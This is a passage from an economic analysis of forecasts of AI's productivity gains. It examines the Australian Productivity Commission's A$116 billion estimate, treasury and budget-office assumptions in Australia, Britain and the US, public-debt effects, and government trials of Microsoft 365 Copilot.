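The A$116 billion estimate depends heavily on the two even splits. If all adoption involved custom systems that saved only labour, the gain would be A$57 billion. If it all involved prebuilt products that saved labour and capital, the gain would be A$195 billion. The Commission's estimate falls near the middle of this range because it chose an even split both times, and nothing in its evidence favours that over, say, a split of 30 to 70. The labour share matters much less. Raising it from 53% to 60% would reduce the gain only to about A$107 billion, because a higher labour share increases the MFP gain but reduces the investment that follows.

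The Commission examined exposure less than any other input, although its result rises in direct proportion to exposure. The Productivity Commission's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a submission to a parliamentary inquiry, cites a study by the consulting firm McKinsey in which the share of Australians' working time that technology could automate rose from 44% in 2019 to 62% in 2023. McKinsey's measure is broader than the exposure in Acemoglu's formula, so 62% cannot simply replace the 20%. But after rising that much in four years, McKinsey's share is unlikely to stay constant over the next ten.

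### Is 2.3% a minimum?

The Productivity Commission wrote that gains of "at least 2.3%" were likely. The 2.3% is the formula's result for the chosen inputs, not a minimum. The Commission based "at least" on a comparison with other studies. It set aside Acemoglu's estimate as too pessimistic, and that of Misch and colleagues because it used the same low adoption rate. The remaining central estimates were all higher than 2.3%.

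Their ranges give less support, because every study the Commission relied on, apart from the comparison with electricity and computers, allows for a gain of 2.3% or less. The low ends of the three task-based ranges fall between 0.7% and 2.3%, and those of the Goldman Sachs and McKinsey ranges are equivalent to MFP gains of 1.5% to 2%.

A better argument for treating 2.3% as a low estimate is that the formula leaves out new products and faster science, and the Commission made several cautious assumptions. For example, it barely allowed for further cost reductions in prebuilt products and did not raise the saving per task to reflect newer models. It was less cautious about custom systems and the speed of adoption. The 2.3% is best read as a central estimate of AI's effect on existing work, though the true figure could be further above it than below it.

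Critics have instead read it as a maximum. Bill Browne, who writes for The Point, an outlet run by the Australia Institute, reported in September 2026 that the Commission's estimate was "anywhere between an extra $26 billion and $116 billion in ten years' time". The Commission did publish both figures, but they are not the lower and upper ends of its own forecast. The A$26 billion, which appears in the final report but not the interim one, is the value of a 0.5% gain in MFP, the lowest result in the other studies. The highest result was a 13% gain, which the same conversion would turn into about A$655 billion, a figure the Commission did not publish.

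Browne also argued that if the Commission's modelling is right, AI will have failed by the standard of its creators, who promise machines as capable as human experts. But the modelling cannot test that promise, because the Commission assumed AI with roughly the abilities researchers had measured by the early 2020s and then asked how widely firms would use it. With exposure at 20% and a saving of 21.5%, the formula gives an MFP gain of at most 4.3%, even if every firm uses AI on every exposed task and saves capital each time. The small result follows from the assumed abilities, so it is not evidence that AI won't exceed them.

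### What the A$116 billion measures

The A$116 billion is a yearly amount, reached by the end of the decade and based on prices and the size of the economy in 2023–24.

The Productivity Commission's wording obscures this. In the same appendix, the Commission estimates that reforms to data sharing, privacy law and financial reporting could raise labour productivity by 0.5%. It multiplies this by the same A$2.67 trillion and reports "$13 billion annually". For AI, it does the same multiplication but describes the result as an extra A$116 billion "over the next decade".

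Journalists repeated the phrase. Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort* reported that AI could boost the economy by A$116 billion "over the next decade", and Shepparton News reported that it could add more than A$116 billion over the same period. A reader could take either sentence to mean a ten-year total. Davis and colleagues explicitly treated the figure as one, describing it as the "cumulative GDP impact" of AI.

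This mistake makes the forecast look much smaller than it is. A total of A$116 billion spread over ten years would be A$11.6 billion a year. If the yearly gain instead rises to A$116 billion in ten equal steps, the ten-year total is about A$638 billion. The mistake also makes the harms of AI look larger by comparison. Davis and colleagues suggested that AI might add around A$500 million a year to Australians' losses from scams, which is about 4% of A$11.6 billion but 0.4% of the A$116 billion yearly gain that the Commission forecast. On either reading, they are right that the Commission put a dollar figure on the benefits and none on the harms.

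The A$116 billion is also a gross figure, because part of it has to pay for the extra capital. The rise in MFP alone is worth 2.3% of GDP, or A$61 billion. The remaining A$55 billion comes from the equipment, buildings and software that firms buy in response, and it is just enough to give the investors who fund them a normal return. Acemoglu argued that consumers should care about MFP and not GDP, because the additional investment comes out of consumption. The A$55 billion still has value, since investors get their return later, but somebody has to forgo spending to earn it. The A$61 billion is therefore the better guide to how much better off Australians would be.

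The gain after ten years will also be smaller if investment lags. EY (2026) allowed for A$31 billion to A$38 billion of additional investment in its simulation to 2036, and GDP rose by about 1.3% for each 1% gain in MFP. At that ratio, the Commission's 2.3% MFP gain would add about A$80 billion to GDP.

Some of the gain may never appear in the national accounts. The Commission warned that statisticians tend to undercount new products and improvements in quality, especially when they are free. It cited a US study which found that counting free digital content properly would have added 0.11 percentage points a year to GDP growth between 2005 and 2015. An omission of that size in Australia would equal about a quarter of the 0.4 percentage points a year that the Commission forecasts AI will add to growth.

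The A$116 billion also does not measure the effect of any policy. The Productivity Commission said that it could not directly estimate the impact of reforms to AI regulation, and offered the value of AI itself as a benchmark. A headline such as InnovationAus' *PC wants stay on AI rules to unlock $116bn* wrongly implies that the whole amount depends on the rules. Under the Commission's formula, a new law that reduced the adoption rate from 70% to 65% would cost about A$8 billion a year and leave the other A$108 billion unaffected. Estimating the cost of a rule requires knowing how much it would change adoption, which the Commission's calculation does not show.

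### The Commission's earlier caution

In a January 2024 paper, the Productivity Commission said it was "impossible to know to what extent AI will deliver on its potential". In experiments, programmers had worked up to twice as fast with AI and call-centre workers had become 14% more productive, but the Commission found "scant empirical evidence" that using AI made whole firms more productive. Firms that use AI tend to be more productive than others, but they may have been more productive before they adopted it. The Commission also expected gains to take a long time to appear, since factories had taken about two decades to show measurable gains from electricity. When it released the paper and two companion papers, it said that AI might "finally pull productivity growth out of the shallows" but gave no national figure.

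Four months later, the Productivity Commission told the Senate committee on AI that a robust estimate was difficult because firms were still working out how to use a technology that was changing quickly. It instead cited a 2023 estimate from Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry group, that generative AI could add up to A$115 billion to the economy by 2030, or 5% of GDP. The University of Sydney's *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025) urged careful scrutiny of such claims because technology companies have a commercial interest in how Australia regulates them.

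The Commission's own figure, published in August 2025, was only A$1 billion higher than the industry's. The match appears to be a coincidence, since the Commission did not use the industry estimate in its derivation or include it in its table of earlier studies. The industry's figure is the most that generative AI might add by 2030, while the Commission's is what it considered a cautious estimate for all kinds of AI by about 2035. The Commission's forecast is therefore much more restrained.

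Since the Commission's earlier papers, the Treasurer had asked for numbers and economists had developed a task-based method for estimating them. The five task-based estimates that the Commission compared all date from 2024 or 2025, and they range from 0.5% to 13%. That range left the size of the gain unsettled, but the Commission could now identify which assumptions separated a low estimate from a high one, which it could not have done in January 2024.

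The interim report invited comments on the data and method behind the Commission's estimates. The Commission then received more than 700 submissions across all parts of the inquiry, and its final report kept every input to the AI calculation unchanged. The Commission's chair, Danielle Wood, was still using the result in June 2026, rounded to a 4% gain in labour productivity over the decade. "Not much else is going to give you something of that magnitude," Wood said, as quoted in CommBank's *AI, investment and regulatory reform key to lifting Australia’s flat productivity* (2026). The Commission's own appendix supports this on paper, with an estimate for AI about nine times that for the three data reforms combined.

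## What do treasuries and budget watchdogs assume about AI?

Official forecasters expect AI to raise productivity growth, but they include little of the gain in the forecasts that governments use to set budgets. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) includes about 0.1 of a percentage point a year. Australia's Treasury is counting on AI to help return labour productivity growth to 1.2% a year, a figure it chose in 2022. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) thinks AI could eventually raise productivity growth by up to 0.8 of a percentage point, but it expects most of that gain to come after its five-year forecast ends, and it has lowered its productivity growth forecast for those five years.

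### Why a budget needs a cautious figure

Ministers use Treasury's forecast to set taxes, spending and borrowing, so a mistake in it costs the government money, unlike a mistake in the Productivity Commission's A$116 billion estimate. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *2026-27 Medium-Term Budget Outlook* puts federal revenue at 26.4% of GDP, so an economy A$116 billion larger would bring in about A$31 billion more a year. If a government committed that money in advance to hospitals and tax cuts, and firms then took up only half of the profitable uses of AI, revenue would be A$15 billion short by the tenth year. If the shortfall grew by the same amount each year, the government would have borrowed about A$84 billion by then to cover it, before interest.

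A government can adjust more easily when AI's gains exceed the forecast than when they fall short. It can repay debt or cut taxes once the extra money arrives, whereas voters who have already been given a tax cut will resist losing it. But a forecast that is too low can also do harm, by pushing a government into tax rises or spending cuts that it did not need.

Treasuries therefore rely mostly on history. Treasury told the parliamentary committee on productivity that innovation and world events make productivity growth hard to predict, so beyond the budget's four-year estimates it uses an assumption informed by long-run trends and by what other countries do. The same submission listed the long-run assumptions of four other official forecasters, which were 1.5% a year at the OBR, 1.4% at the CBO, 0.9% at New Zealand's Treasury and 0.8% at Canada's Department of Finance. The highest and lowest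 differ by 0.7 of a percentage point, more than the whole annual gain that the Productivity Commission expects from AI.

The law requires Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office to use the economic assumptions in the government's budget, so it cannot use a different productivity assumption in its main projection.

### Australia's 1.2%

On 1 September 2026, the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, publicised a detailed analysis of AI's economic effects that Treasury had given him. His opinion piece in The Australian Financial Review that day, *Australia can be big winner from AI revolution*, quoted the analysis's description of AI as the first "substantive, credible global productivity growth accelerant in almost 2 decades". But according to the journalist Michelle Grattan's account in Switzer's *Can AI fix Australia’s productivity flatline?*, Treasury kept its long-run assumption of 1.2% annual productivity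 growth and said that the Commission's estimates imply AI will supply "some, but not all" of it.

The Commission's estimate of 4.3% over ten years is about 0.4 of a percentage point a year, or a third of the 1.2%. Treasury puts the current underlying growth rate at between 0.5% and 0.8%. Adding the Commission's AI gain brings growth to between 0.9% and 1.2%, which closes the gap only if the underlying rate is at the top of Treasury's range. Slower investment would leave a larger gap, as would any overlap between the two figures, since some of today's growth may already come from AI.

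A more serious problem is that Treasury applies the 1.2% to most of the next forty years, while the Commission estimated a one-time increase in the level of productivity that is complete after ten. Suppose productivity grows by 0.8% a year without AI, and AI adds 4.3% once. After forty years, output per hour would be about 43% higher than today. At 1.2% a year it would be 61% higher, so the economy would be about 11% less productive than Treasury assumes. The Commission's estimate therefore can't support Treasury's assumption beyond the first decade. Growth would stay at 1.2% until the 2060s only if AI kept improving what firms can do or other sources of growth recovered.

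Treasury also describes a better and a worse case. If AI advances quickly abroad and spreads widely in Australia, long-run productivity growth could be between 1.5% and 2%. If innovation and adoption are weak, and problems such as trade barriers offset AI's contribution, growth could stay at 0.5% to 0.8%.

| Treasury's case | Growth a year | Level after ten years, compared with the 1.2% path | Rise in output per hour over forty years |
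|---|---|---|---|
| Upside | 1.5% to 2% | 3% to 8% higher | 81% to 121% |
| Main assumption | 1.2% | same | 61% |
| Downside | 0.5% to 0.8% | 4% to 7% lower | 22% to 38% |

The last two columns are calculated from Treasury's growth rates and ignore the years it takes to reach each rate. The downside assumes growth stays at its present rate, so even the main assumption of 1.2% depends on what Treasury calls "a significant improvement in growth over the transition period". Treasury expects this improvement partly because most firms have done little with AI so far. About two-thirds of Australian businesses report using AI in some form, but fewer than one in ten describe their use as significant.

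### Where the 1.2% came from

Treasury based its 1.2% assumption on past productivity growth, not on an estimate of AI's contribution. Until 2022 it assumed 1.5%, which was then about the average of the previous thirty years. It cut the figure to 1.2%, about the average of the previous twenty, because growth had been weak for so long in Australia and abroad.

The twenty-year average has since fallen. In a March 2026 speech, published by Treasury as *Address to the Australian Business Economists, Melbourne*, Chalmers said that productivity growth of 1.0% over the past year was above that average. The 1.2% assumption, chosen to match the average, is therefore now higher than it. However, Greg Jericho, in The Point's *The Intergenerational Report has found its shiny new toy*, describes the 1.2% as based on a thirty-year average, the longer period that Treasury had moved away from in 2022.

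A long average is still defensible because it includes the gains from personal computers and the internet. A forecaster who uses it already assumes that some new technology will come along, and AI is the obvious candidate. But the average also includes the effects of the 1990s economic reforms, so AI would have to make up for the absence of similar reforms as well.

In the March speech, Chalmers announced that Treasury would keep its assumption of 1.2% productivity growth but expected to reach it in about five years instead of two. The delay leaves a permanent loss of output. The Qldr's *Tax changes won’t deliver productivity or GDP boost* (2026) gives the Reserve Bank's medium-term assumption as 0.7%. If productivity growth starts there and rises to 1.2% in equal yearly steps, taking five years instead of two leaves output per hour about 0.75% lower than it would otherwise have been. In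 an economy of about A$3 trillion, that is more than A$20 billion a year, of which the federal government would have collected about A$6 billion.

Treasury's own revision also covered migration, births and workforce participation. Together the changes left GDP a quarter to half a percentage point weaker in the middle years of the budget estimates. Treasury also concluded that the economy had no spare capacity. It reached these conclusions despite better prospects from AI, which Chalmers named among the possible upsides in the same speech.

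### The 2026 Intergenerational Report

Treasury's forty-year projections, released on 21 September 2026, have a 30-page chapter on AI, the first in the report. Treasury kept its productivity assumption at 1.2%. On that basis, it projects that real income per person will be 55% higher by 2065–66. It expects the budget deficit to shrink to 0.3% of GDP in 2036–37 and then widen to 1.8% by 2065–66, as the costs of an older population rise.

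The press disagreed about how much of this depended on AI. Michael West Media's *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* (2026), an AAP news agency story about the earlier analysis that the regional newspaper Kyabram Free Press ran under the same title, reported that AI could provide productivity gains "to the tune of 1.2 per cent a year by 2030". Treasury expects that much growth from all sources combined, but the story credited all of it to AI. Gains of 1.2% a year from AI alone would come to 12.7% after ten years, about three times the Commission's estimate, and would be on top of any growth without AI.

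When the full projections came out, Switzer (2026), in *2065*, wrote that Chalmers was relying on AI for forty years of budget arithmetic. That is closer to the truth, because growth has to rise from its present rate and AI is Treasury's most specific reason to expect that. But Treasury was already using 1.2% before it had an estimate for AI, and it didn't raise the figure afterward. If the government had relied on AI for the budget, it would have used the upside case. Bill Browne makes the opposite complaint in The Point's *The Government is hyping artificial intelligence*, that ministers talk of transformation while Treasury forecasts ordinary growth.

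### Britain's lower forecast

The OBR published *Forecasting productivity* (2025) in November 2025 with the official forecast for that month's budget. The paper reviews Britain's productivity record and sets out a central forecast with alternative scenarios. In the central forecast, the OBR cut trend productivity growth, which leaves out temporary ups and downs, from 1.3% a year to 1.0%.

That cut lowers forecast output per hour by about 1.5% after five years. The OBR calculated that it would reduce tax revenue by £16 billion in 2029–30. Other changes to the forecast, including higher inflation and wages, offset the loss. Without them, the Chancellor would have had to raise taxes, cut spending or borrow more. This is the clearest recent case of a productivity assumption directly changing a government's choices.

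The OBR also estimated that AI could raise annual productivity growth by up to 0.8 percentage points within ten years, more than twice the size of the downgrade. It stressed how uncertain the figure was and expected most of the effect in the second half of that period, after the budget forecast ends. The government's budget rules applied to 2029–30, so a gain in 2033 could not help it meet them.

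A 0.8-point lift in annual productivity growth can also produce different total gains, depending on when it arrives. If productivity grew 0.8 points faster from the first year, output per hour would be 8.3% higher after ten years than otherwise. If the lift instead built up in ten equal steps, reaching 0.8 points in the last year, the gain would be about 4.5%, close to the Productivity Commission's 4.3% for Australia. If nothing happened for five years and the lift then built up over the next five, the gain would be 2.4%.

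Like Australia's Treasury, the OBR has been more optimistic about the long term than about the next few years. The 1.5% in Treasury's list is the OBR's long-term assumption, half a percentage point above its new medium-term forecast.

### The American 0.1

The CBO includes AI directly in its main forecast. In its ten-year outlook, CBO (2026) expects generative AI, which produces text, images and code, to add about 0.1 of a percentage point a year to productivity growth as more businesses adopt it. This adds up to 1% after ten years, which is about twice the estimate from Acemoglu's inputs but well below most other task-based estimates.

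The number is small because the CBO expects adoption to be gradual. It also expects an ageing population and slow growth in the labour supply to cancel out much of the benefit, so GDP growth slows later in the decade even with AI. The CBO projects that federal debt held by the public will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036, above the previous record of 106% in 1946.

The Trump administration has been far more optimistic. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, made 3% annual growth one of his main economic targets. The Federal Reserve puts potential growth at about 2%, according to The Financial Express' *What AI windfall?*. To reach 3%, AI alone would have to add a full percentage point a year, which is ten times the CBO's figure.

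A rough calculation shows why a higher estimate is tempting. It assumes that the government collects 17.8% of any extra output, the CBO's revenue share for 2036, and that interest rates and spending in dollars stay the same. An extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would then reduce debt in 2036 by about two points, from 120% of GDP to 118%. This only illustrates the size of the effect, because the CBO's projection already includes the 0.1 points. An extra full point would reduce debt to about 100% of GDP, so the debt ratio would stop rising. An administration that assumes the full point can promise tax cuts and stable debt together, which it couldn't do using the CBO's estimate.

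But spending and interest rates would also change. Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to have only a tiny effect on American debt in ten years' time. According to Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*, he thinks government spending may rise with growth and that faster growth would do little to curb the cost of social security. New retirees' pensions depend on their past wages, so if AI raises wages, it will eventually raise pensions too.

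Kevin Khang, an economist at the investment company Vanguard, thinks growth of 3% a year until 2040 is the most likely outcome. He still expects debt to rise to around 120% of GDP, and says AI is "just buying us the time" to bring the budget under control. Khang and Smetters disagree about growth, but both expect ageing to outweigh it. Their shared view is a better guide than the rough calculation, which gives the most favourable result because it leaves spending unchanged.

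### The official figures on one scale

The IMF's January 2026 *World Economic Outlook Update* said that AI could add between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth in the medium term, depending on how quickly countries adopt it and how well prepared they are. The IMF also said that AI could add up to 0.3 points in 2026 alone, which Chalmers quoted in his opinion piece as the effect of investment in AI. Spending on data centres counts towards GDP as soon as builders and suppliers do the work, whether or not the finished centres make anyone more productive. The 0.3 figure therefore belongs in a forecast of demand, and multiplying it by ten would not give the productivity gain over a decade.

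The most fully published methods are in two OECD research papers. *Miracle or Myth?* built the first version of the task-based calculation for the United States. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* extended it to the rest of the G7, using comparable data on how many firms use AI and three scenarios for future adoption. The estimated gains are highest in countries that specialise in industries highly exposed to AI. The paper suggests that Britain could gain as much as the United States, while Italy and Japan would gain about half as much because adoption is lower and the industries that would benefit are smaller.

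The table compounds each yearly gain to get the level after ten years, except in the Commission's row, where the yearly gain is calculated from the level.

| Source | What it measures | Horizon | Points a year | Level after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | US productivity, main forecast | 2026 to 2036 | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Productivity Commission | Australian labour productivity | ten years | 0.4 | 4.3% |
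| Treasury's upside case | Australian labour productivity, above the 1.2% | long run | 0.3 to 0.8 | 3.0% to 8.2% |
| OBR | UK productivity, possible lift | within ten years | up to 0.8 | 2.4% to 8.3%, depending on timing |
| IMF | World GDP | medium term | 0.1 to 0.8 | 1.0% to 8.3% |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | US MFP | ten years | 0.25 to 0.6 | 2.5% to 6.2% |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | US labour productivity | ten years | 0.4 to 0.9 | 4.1% to 9.4% |
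| *Macroeconomic productivity gains* | Labour productivity, highly exposed G7 countries | ten years | 0.4 to 1.3 | 4.1% to 13.8% |

The CBO's figure is the lowest of the single estimates and the one on which a budget forecast most directly depends. The OECD researchers could publish a range with a top more than three times its bottom because nobody has to set a tax rate by it. A budget needs one number for each year, and a forecaster who has to choose will tend towards the low end of such a range. This difference in purpose explains some of the gap between the official figures and the research. Prudence does not explain all of it, because the CBO's task is to forecast the most likely outcome under current law, and its estimate will have been too low if AI adds half a point a year.

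The extra 0.3 to 0.8 of a point in Treasury's row is the difference between its upside case and its main assumption. The main assumption already includes some AI, so AI's total contribution in the upside case would be larger than the table shows. New Zealand and Canada have no rows because the long-run assumptions in Treasury's list cover productivity growth from all sources, with no separate amount for AI.

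### What productivity does to public debt

Economists usually measure public debt against GDP, and a simple equation describes how the ratio changes from one year to the next:

b₁ = b₀ × (1 + i)/(1 + g) − p

Here b₀ is last year's debt as a share of GDP and b₁ is this year's. The interest rate on the debt is i, the growth rate of GDP in current prices is g, and p is the primary balance, the budget surplus before interest payments. If i equals g and the primary balance is zero, the debt ratio doesn't change. Faster growth lowers the ratio by making the economy larger relative to the existing debt, and usually also by raising tax revenue, which increases the primary surplus.

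The first of these effects is small in Australia because federal gross debt is only 34% of GDP. If the interest rate and the growth rate are both 4.4% and growth then drops to 3.6%, the debt-to-GDP ratio rises by about 0.25 percentage points a year. The same drop would add about 0.8 percentage points a year in the United States, where debt is about three times as large relative to the economy.

The Parliamentary Budget Office tested this change over the decades to 2069–70. In its middle scenario, growth and interest rates both reach 4.4% and governments run modest surpluses. When it lowered growth to 3.6%, debt still fell to around 5% of GDP. When it left growth unchanged but assumed a balanced budget instead of a surplus of 1.6% of GDP, debt stayed near 30%. Debt tended downwards in 24 of the 27 combinations of growth, interest rates and budget balances it tested.

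These results leave out most of the damage that weak productivity does, because the Parliamentary Budget Office held the budget balance near its middle path when it lowered growth. It therefore assumed that governments would make up for any lost revenue with higher taxes or lower spending. A test of how much AI matters to the budget has to let the balance change. The office warned that growth may not return to its historical average, mainly because of weaker productivity, and that the unfavourable scenarios may be more likely to persist than the favourable ones.

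An older Treasury sensitivity test does allow the budget to deteriorate. An earlier Intergenerational Report assumed productivity growth of 1.5%, and Treasury also tested 1.2%. Firstlinks, an Australian investment newsletter, reports that at the lower rate the economy and incomes would be 9% to 10% smaller by 2060–61, and the annual deficit would be wider by 2.2% of GDP. That increase, from a 0.3-point difference too small to notice in any one year's statistics, is larger than the entire deficit of 1.8% of GDP that Treasury now projects for 2065–66.

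The deficit widens even as a share of a smaller economy because revenue falls by more than output. Australia's income tax thresholds do not rise automatically with wages, so people pay a larger share of their income in tax as they earn more (bracket creep). The Parliamentary Budget Office expects this to raise personal income tax from 12.6% of GDP to 14.7% in ten years. Slower productivity growth means slower wage growth and less bracket creep. The deficit also widens because some spending rises with prices regardless of productivity, and each year's deficit adds to the interest bill.

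Applying the old result to the new projections gives a rough estimate of the effect on the budget. If each 0.3 of a point is worth 2.2% of GDP, growth of 1.5% would turn the deficit for 2065–66 into a small surplus, while Treasury's downside case of 0.5% to 0.8% would raise the deficit to roughly 5% to 7% of GDP. The true effects would not be exactly proportional, and the tax system has changed since the earlier report. Even so, the comparison shows that Treasury's choice between 1.2% and its other cases matters much more than the CBO's 0.1 of a point.

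Debt projections for the next ten years also depend on productivity assumptions. In April, Cranston (2026) put the Reserve Bank's lower productivity assumptions into the Parliamentary Budget Office's public budget tool for *Government's debt mountain will keep on rising under productivity rate, analysis shows*. Treasury had projected that debt would peak in 2028, but under the lower assumptions it kept rising well into the next decade. The calculation used the December 2025 budget update. The May 2026 budget added revenue from higher oil prices, savings on disability support and changes to property and investment taxes. The Parliamentary Budget Office then projected that debt would fall to 28.3% of GDP by 2036–37. Rerunning Cranston's test on the newer budget would probably show lower debt.

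Tax policy can matter as much as AI over this shorter period. The Parliamentary Budget Office projects surpluses from 2034–35, assuming no further income tax cuts. If governments instead raised the tax thresholds each year with prices, a surplus in that period would be unlikely.

Higher productivity may also bring in less tax than these tests imply. Governments often tax profits and other capital income more lightly than wages, so if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of firms, revenue will grow more slowly than GDP. The loss of bracket creep (wage growth pushing workers into higher tax brackets) would make this worse in Australia, where much of the projected improvement in the budget comes from taxes on wages.

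### Would AI raise or lower interest rates?

In the United States, optimism about AI has become an argument for lower interest rates. Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump nominated in January 2026 to chair the Federal Reserve, had argued a few months earlier that AI would hold inflation down. If firms can produce more with the same workers, wages and spending can grow faster before prices start to rise, and the central bank can keep rates lower than it otherwise would.

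Treasury's submission to the productivity committee accepts this point about inflation but also describes an opposing effect through the neutral interest rate, the rate at which monetary policy neither stimulates nor slows the economy. When productivity grows faster, new investments earn more and firms want to borrow more to fund them, so the neutral rate tends to rise. A central bank that cut rates because of AI could end up stimulating an economy that didn't need it.

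So far, the borrowing has come before most of the productivity gains. In its September analysis, Treasury noted that the large technology companies were increasingly issuing debt to pay for their AI investments, and so were already drawing on the world's savings. It expected households to offset part of this pressure on savings by saving more, either because they feared for their jobs or because medical advances from AI might mean they had longer retirements to pay for. The pressure would also ease if AI's productivity gains disappointed.

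Local construction adds to the demand. Chalmers put the pipeline of investment in Australian data centres at A$150 billion by 2030, about 5% of a year's GDP. Jericho quotes the Intergenerational Report's warning that building them will "increase competition for capital and resources", and concludes that this will raise interest rates. More competition for builders and electricians is more plausible than higher interest rates, because Australia borrows on world markets, where its own data centres are a small part of the demand.

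World interest rates still affect the Australian budget. Federal gross debt is about A$1 trillion, so a rise of one percentage point would eventually cost about A$10 billion a year, once the government had replaced its old bonds with new ones. That is about a third of the A$31 billion in extra revenue implied by the Commission's estimate. In the United States, the same rise on debt of 101% of GDP would cost about 1% of GDP a year. Even if AI added a percentage point to annual growth for a decade, the extra revenue in the tenth year would be about 1.9% of GDP, and higher interest payments would take more than half of it.

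## Do workplace trials support the assumed time savings?

The Productivity Commission's A$116 billion estimate relies on AI saving 21.5% of the labour in each task people use it for. Results from workplace trials range from a 40% time saving to a 19% loss, depending on the job, the tool and how the researchers measured time. A saving of about a fifth is plausible for tasks that suit AI. The Commission also has to assume that people turn the saved time into extra output, and there is much less evidence for that.

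### The two studies behind the figure

The 21.5% starts from a saving of 27%, the simple average of 14% in one study and 40% in another. The 14% comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents who received an AI assistant at different times, and compared those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. A 2023 version of the paper put the gain at 14% on average and 34% for novices.

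The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also reports signs that AI can disrupt top performers' work. The average gain in a workplace therefore depends on how many novices it employs.

The 40% comes from an online experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (published abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs*, 2023). They gave 453 university-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, with incentives to do them well, and let a random half use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. According to MIT Economics' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, Noy expected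 a smaller gain in real jobs, where people have to check facts and write prompts.

The 27% average combines a 14% increase in issues resolved per hour with a 40% reduction in time taken. Resolving 14% more issues an hour means spending 12% less time on each, so expressing both results as time saved lowers the average only slightly, to 26%. The weighting matters much more, because the average counts customer support and writing equally and leaves out all other work. If the Commission had used only the customer-support result for easy tasks and kept its 7% saving for hard ones, the overall saving would have been 11% and the gain in GDP A$58 billion a year. Using only the writing result would have given a saving of 31% and a gain of A$167 billion.

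### Governments' own trials

Governments have mostly tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The largest trial gave it to 20,000 staff in 12 British government organisations in the last three months of 2024. Users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). That is about 6% of a 7.5-hour working day.

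The 26-minute figure comes from a survey with no comparison group. Staff chose one of several ranges for the time they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts averaged the midpoints and counted the top range as 60 minutes. Only 7,115 of the 20,000 staff responded. If the rest had saved nothing, the average would be 9 minutes, or 2% of the working day. That assumption is extreme, but people who liked the tool were probably more willing to fill in a survey about it.

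The 6% is a share of the whole day, whereas the Commission's 21.5% is a share of the time spent on tasks that people do with AI. The two figures are consistent if staff used Copilot for about 27% of their work. That is believable for an office job, but the Government Digital Service did not measure that share.

Britain's Department for Business and Trade collected more detail for *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It issued 1,000 licences, about 30% of them to randomly chosen staff, and asked everyone to keep a diary for a week. In the 300 usable diaries, staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without. The analysts then counted the time as a loss if someone had not used Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available. This adjustment cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and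 on editing documents from 1.7 hours to 0.4. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour.

Multiplying these averages by the number of times staff recorded each task gives a weekly saving of about 4.6 hours per person, or 2 hours after the correction. If the same share of the 26 minutes saved in the larger trial was wasted work, the corrected saving would be about 11 minutes, or 2.5% of the day. The correction may undervalue new tasks, though, because a summary of a meeting that nobody used to write up may still be useful.

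The department also observed six Copilot users and five colleagues without Copilot completing assigned tasks. The Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes on average, against almost 42 for the others. They also made slides in 11 minutes instead of 18.5, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy while their colleagues scored 5. In Excel they were both slower and less accurate. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results, but the time saved on slides should not count as a productivity gain when the slides were so much less accurate.

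The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had improved productivity, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because measuring productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) had the strongest design among the British trials, comparing 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. It reported a saving of 19 minutes a day. This appears to be an average for each of eight routine tasks, not a total, because it estimated savings of 24 to 26 minutes each for searching, email and summarising. Eight tasks at 19 minutes would total about two and a half hours a day, yet only 30% of users thought they saved more than an hour.

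The 19-minute estimate also depends heavily on one adjustment. The raw difference between users and non-users was 10 minutes, and it barely changed when the analysts adjusted for grade, age and type of job. It rose to 19 minutes when they also adjusted for interest in AI, reasoning that enthusiasts may spend longer on these tasks anyway. But they measured that interest after staff had been using Copilot for months, and using it may have changed how interested they were.

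In Australia, staff in 56 federal agencies volunteered for a six-month trial with nearly 5,765 licences. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) reports perceived savings of around an hour a day on summarising, writing first drafts and searching for information. A table reproduced by The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the saving on summarising at 1.1 hours a day, based on 330 respondents. Only a third of participants used Copilot daily, so most cannot have saved that much every day. The agency also said that checking and editing Copilot's output had cancelled some of the savings.

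The Australian Treasury ran its own 14-week trial of Copilot with 218 staff in 2024. Its *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) reports that most used Copilot two or three times a week or less. TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn’t treasured by Australian government* reports that 6% expected it to be of little or no use before the trial, and 59% found that it was afterwards. The evaluators did not measure time saved and found no clear evidence of better work. They calculated that a mid-level official would cover the cost of the licence by moving 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value tasks. That is 0.6% of a working week, so Copilot could easily be worth buying even if it did very little for national productivity.

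| Trial | Scale | Responses analysed | Comparison with non-users | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 licences | 7,115 | none | 26 minutes a day |
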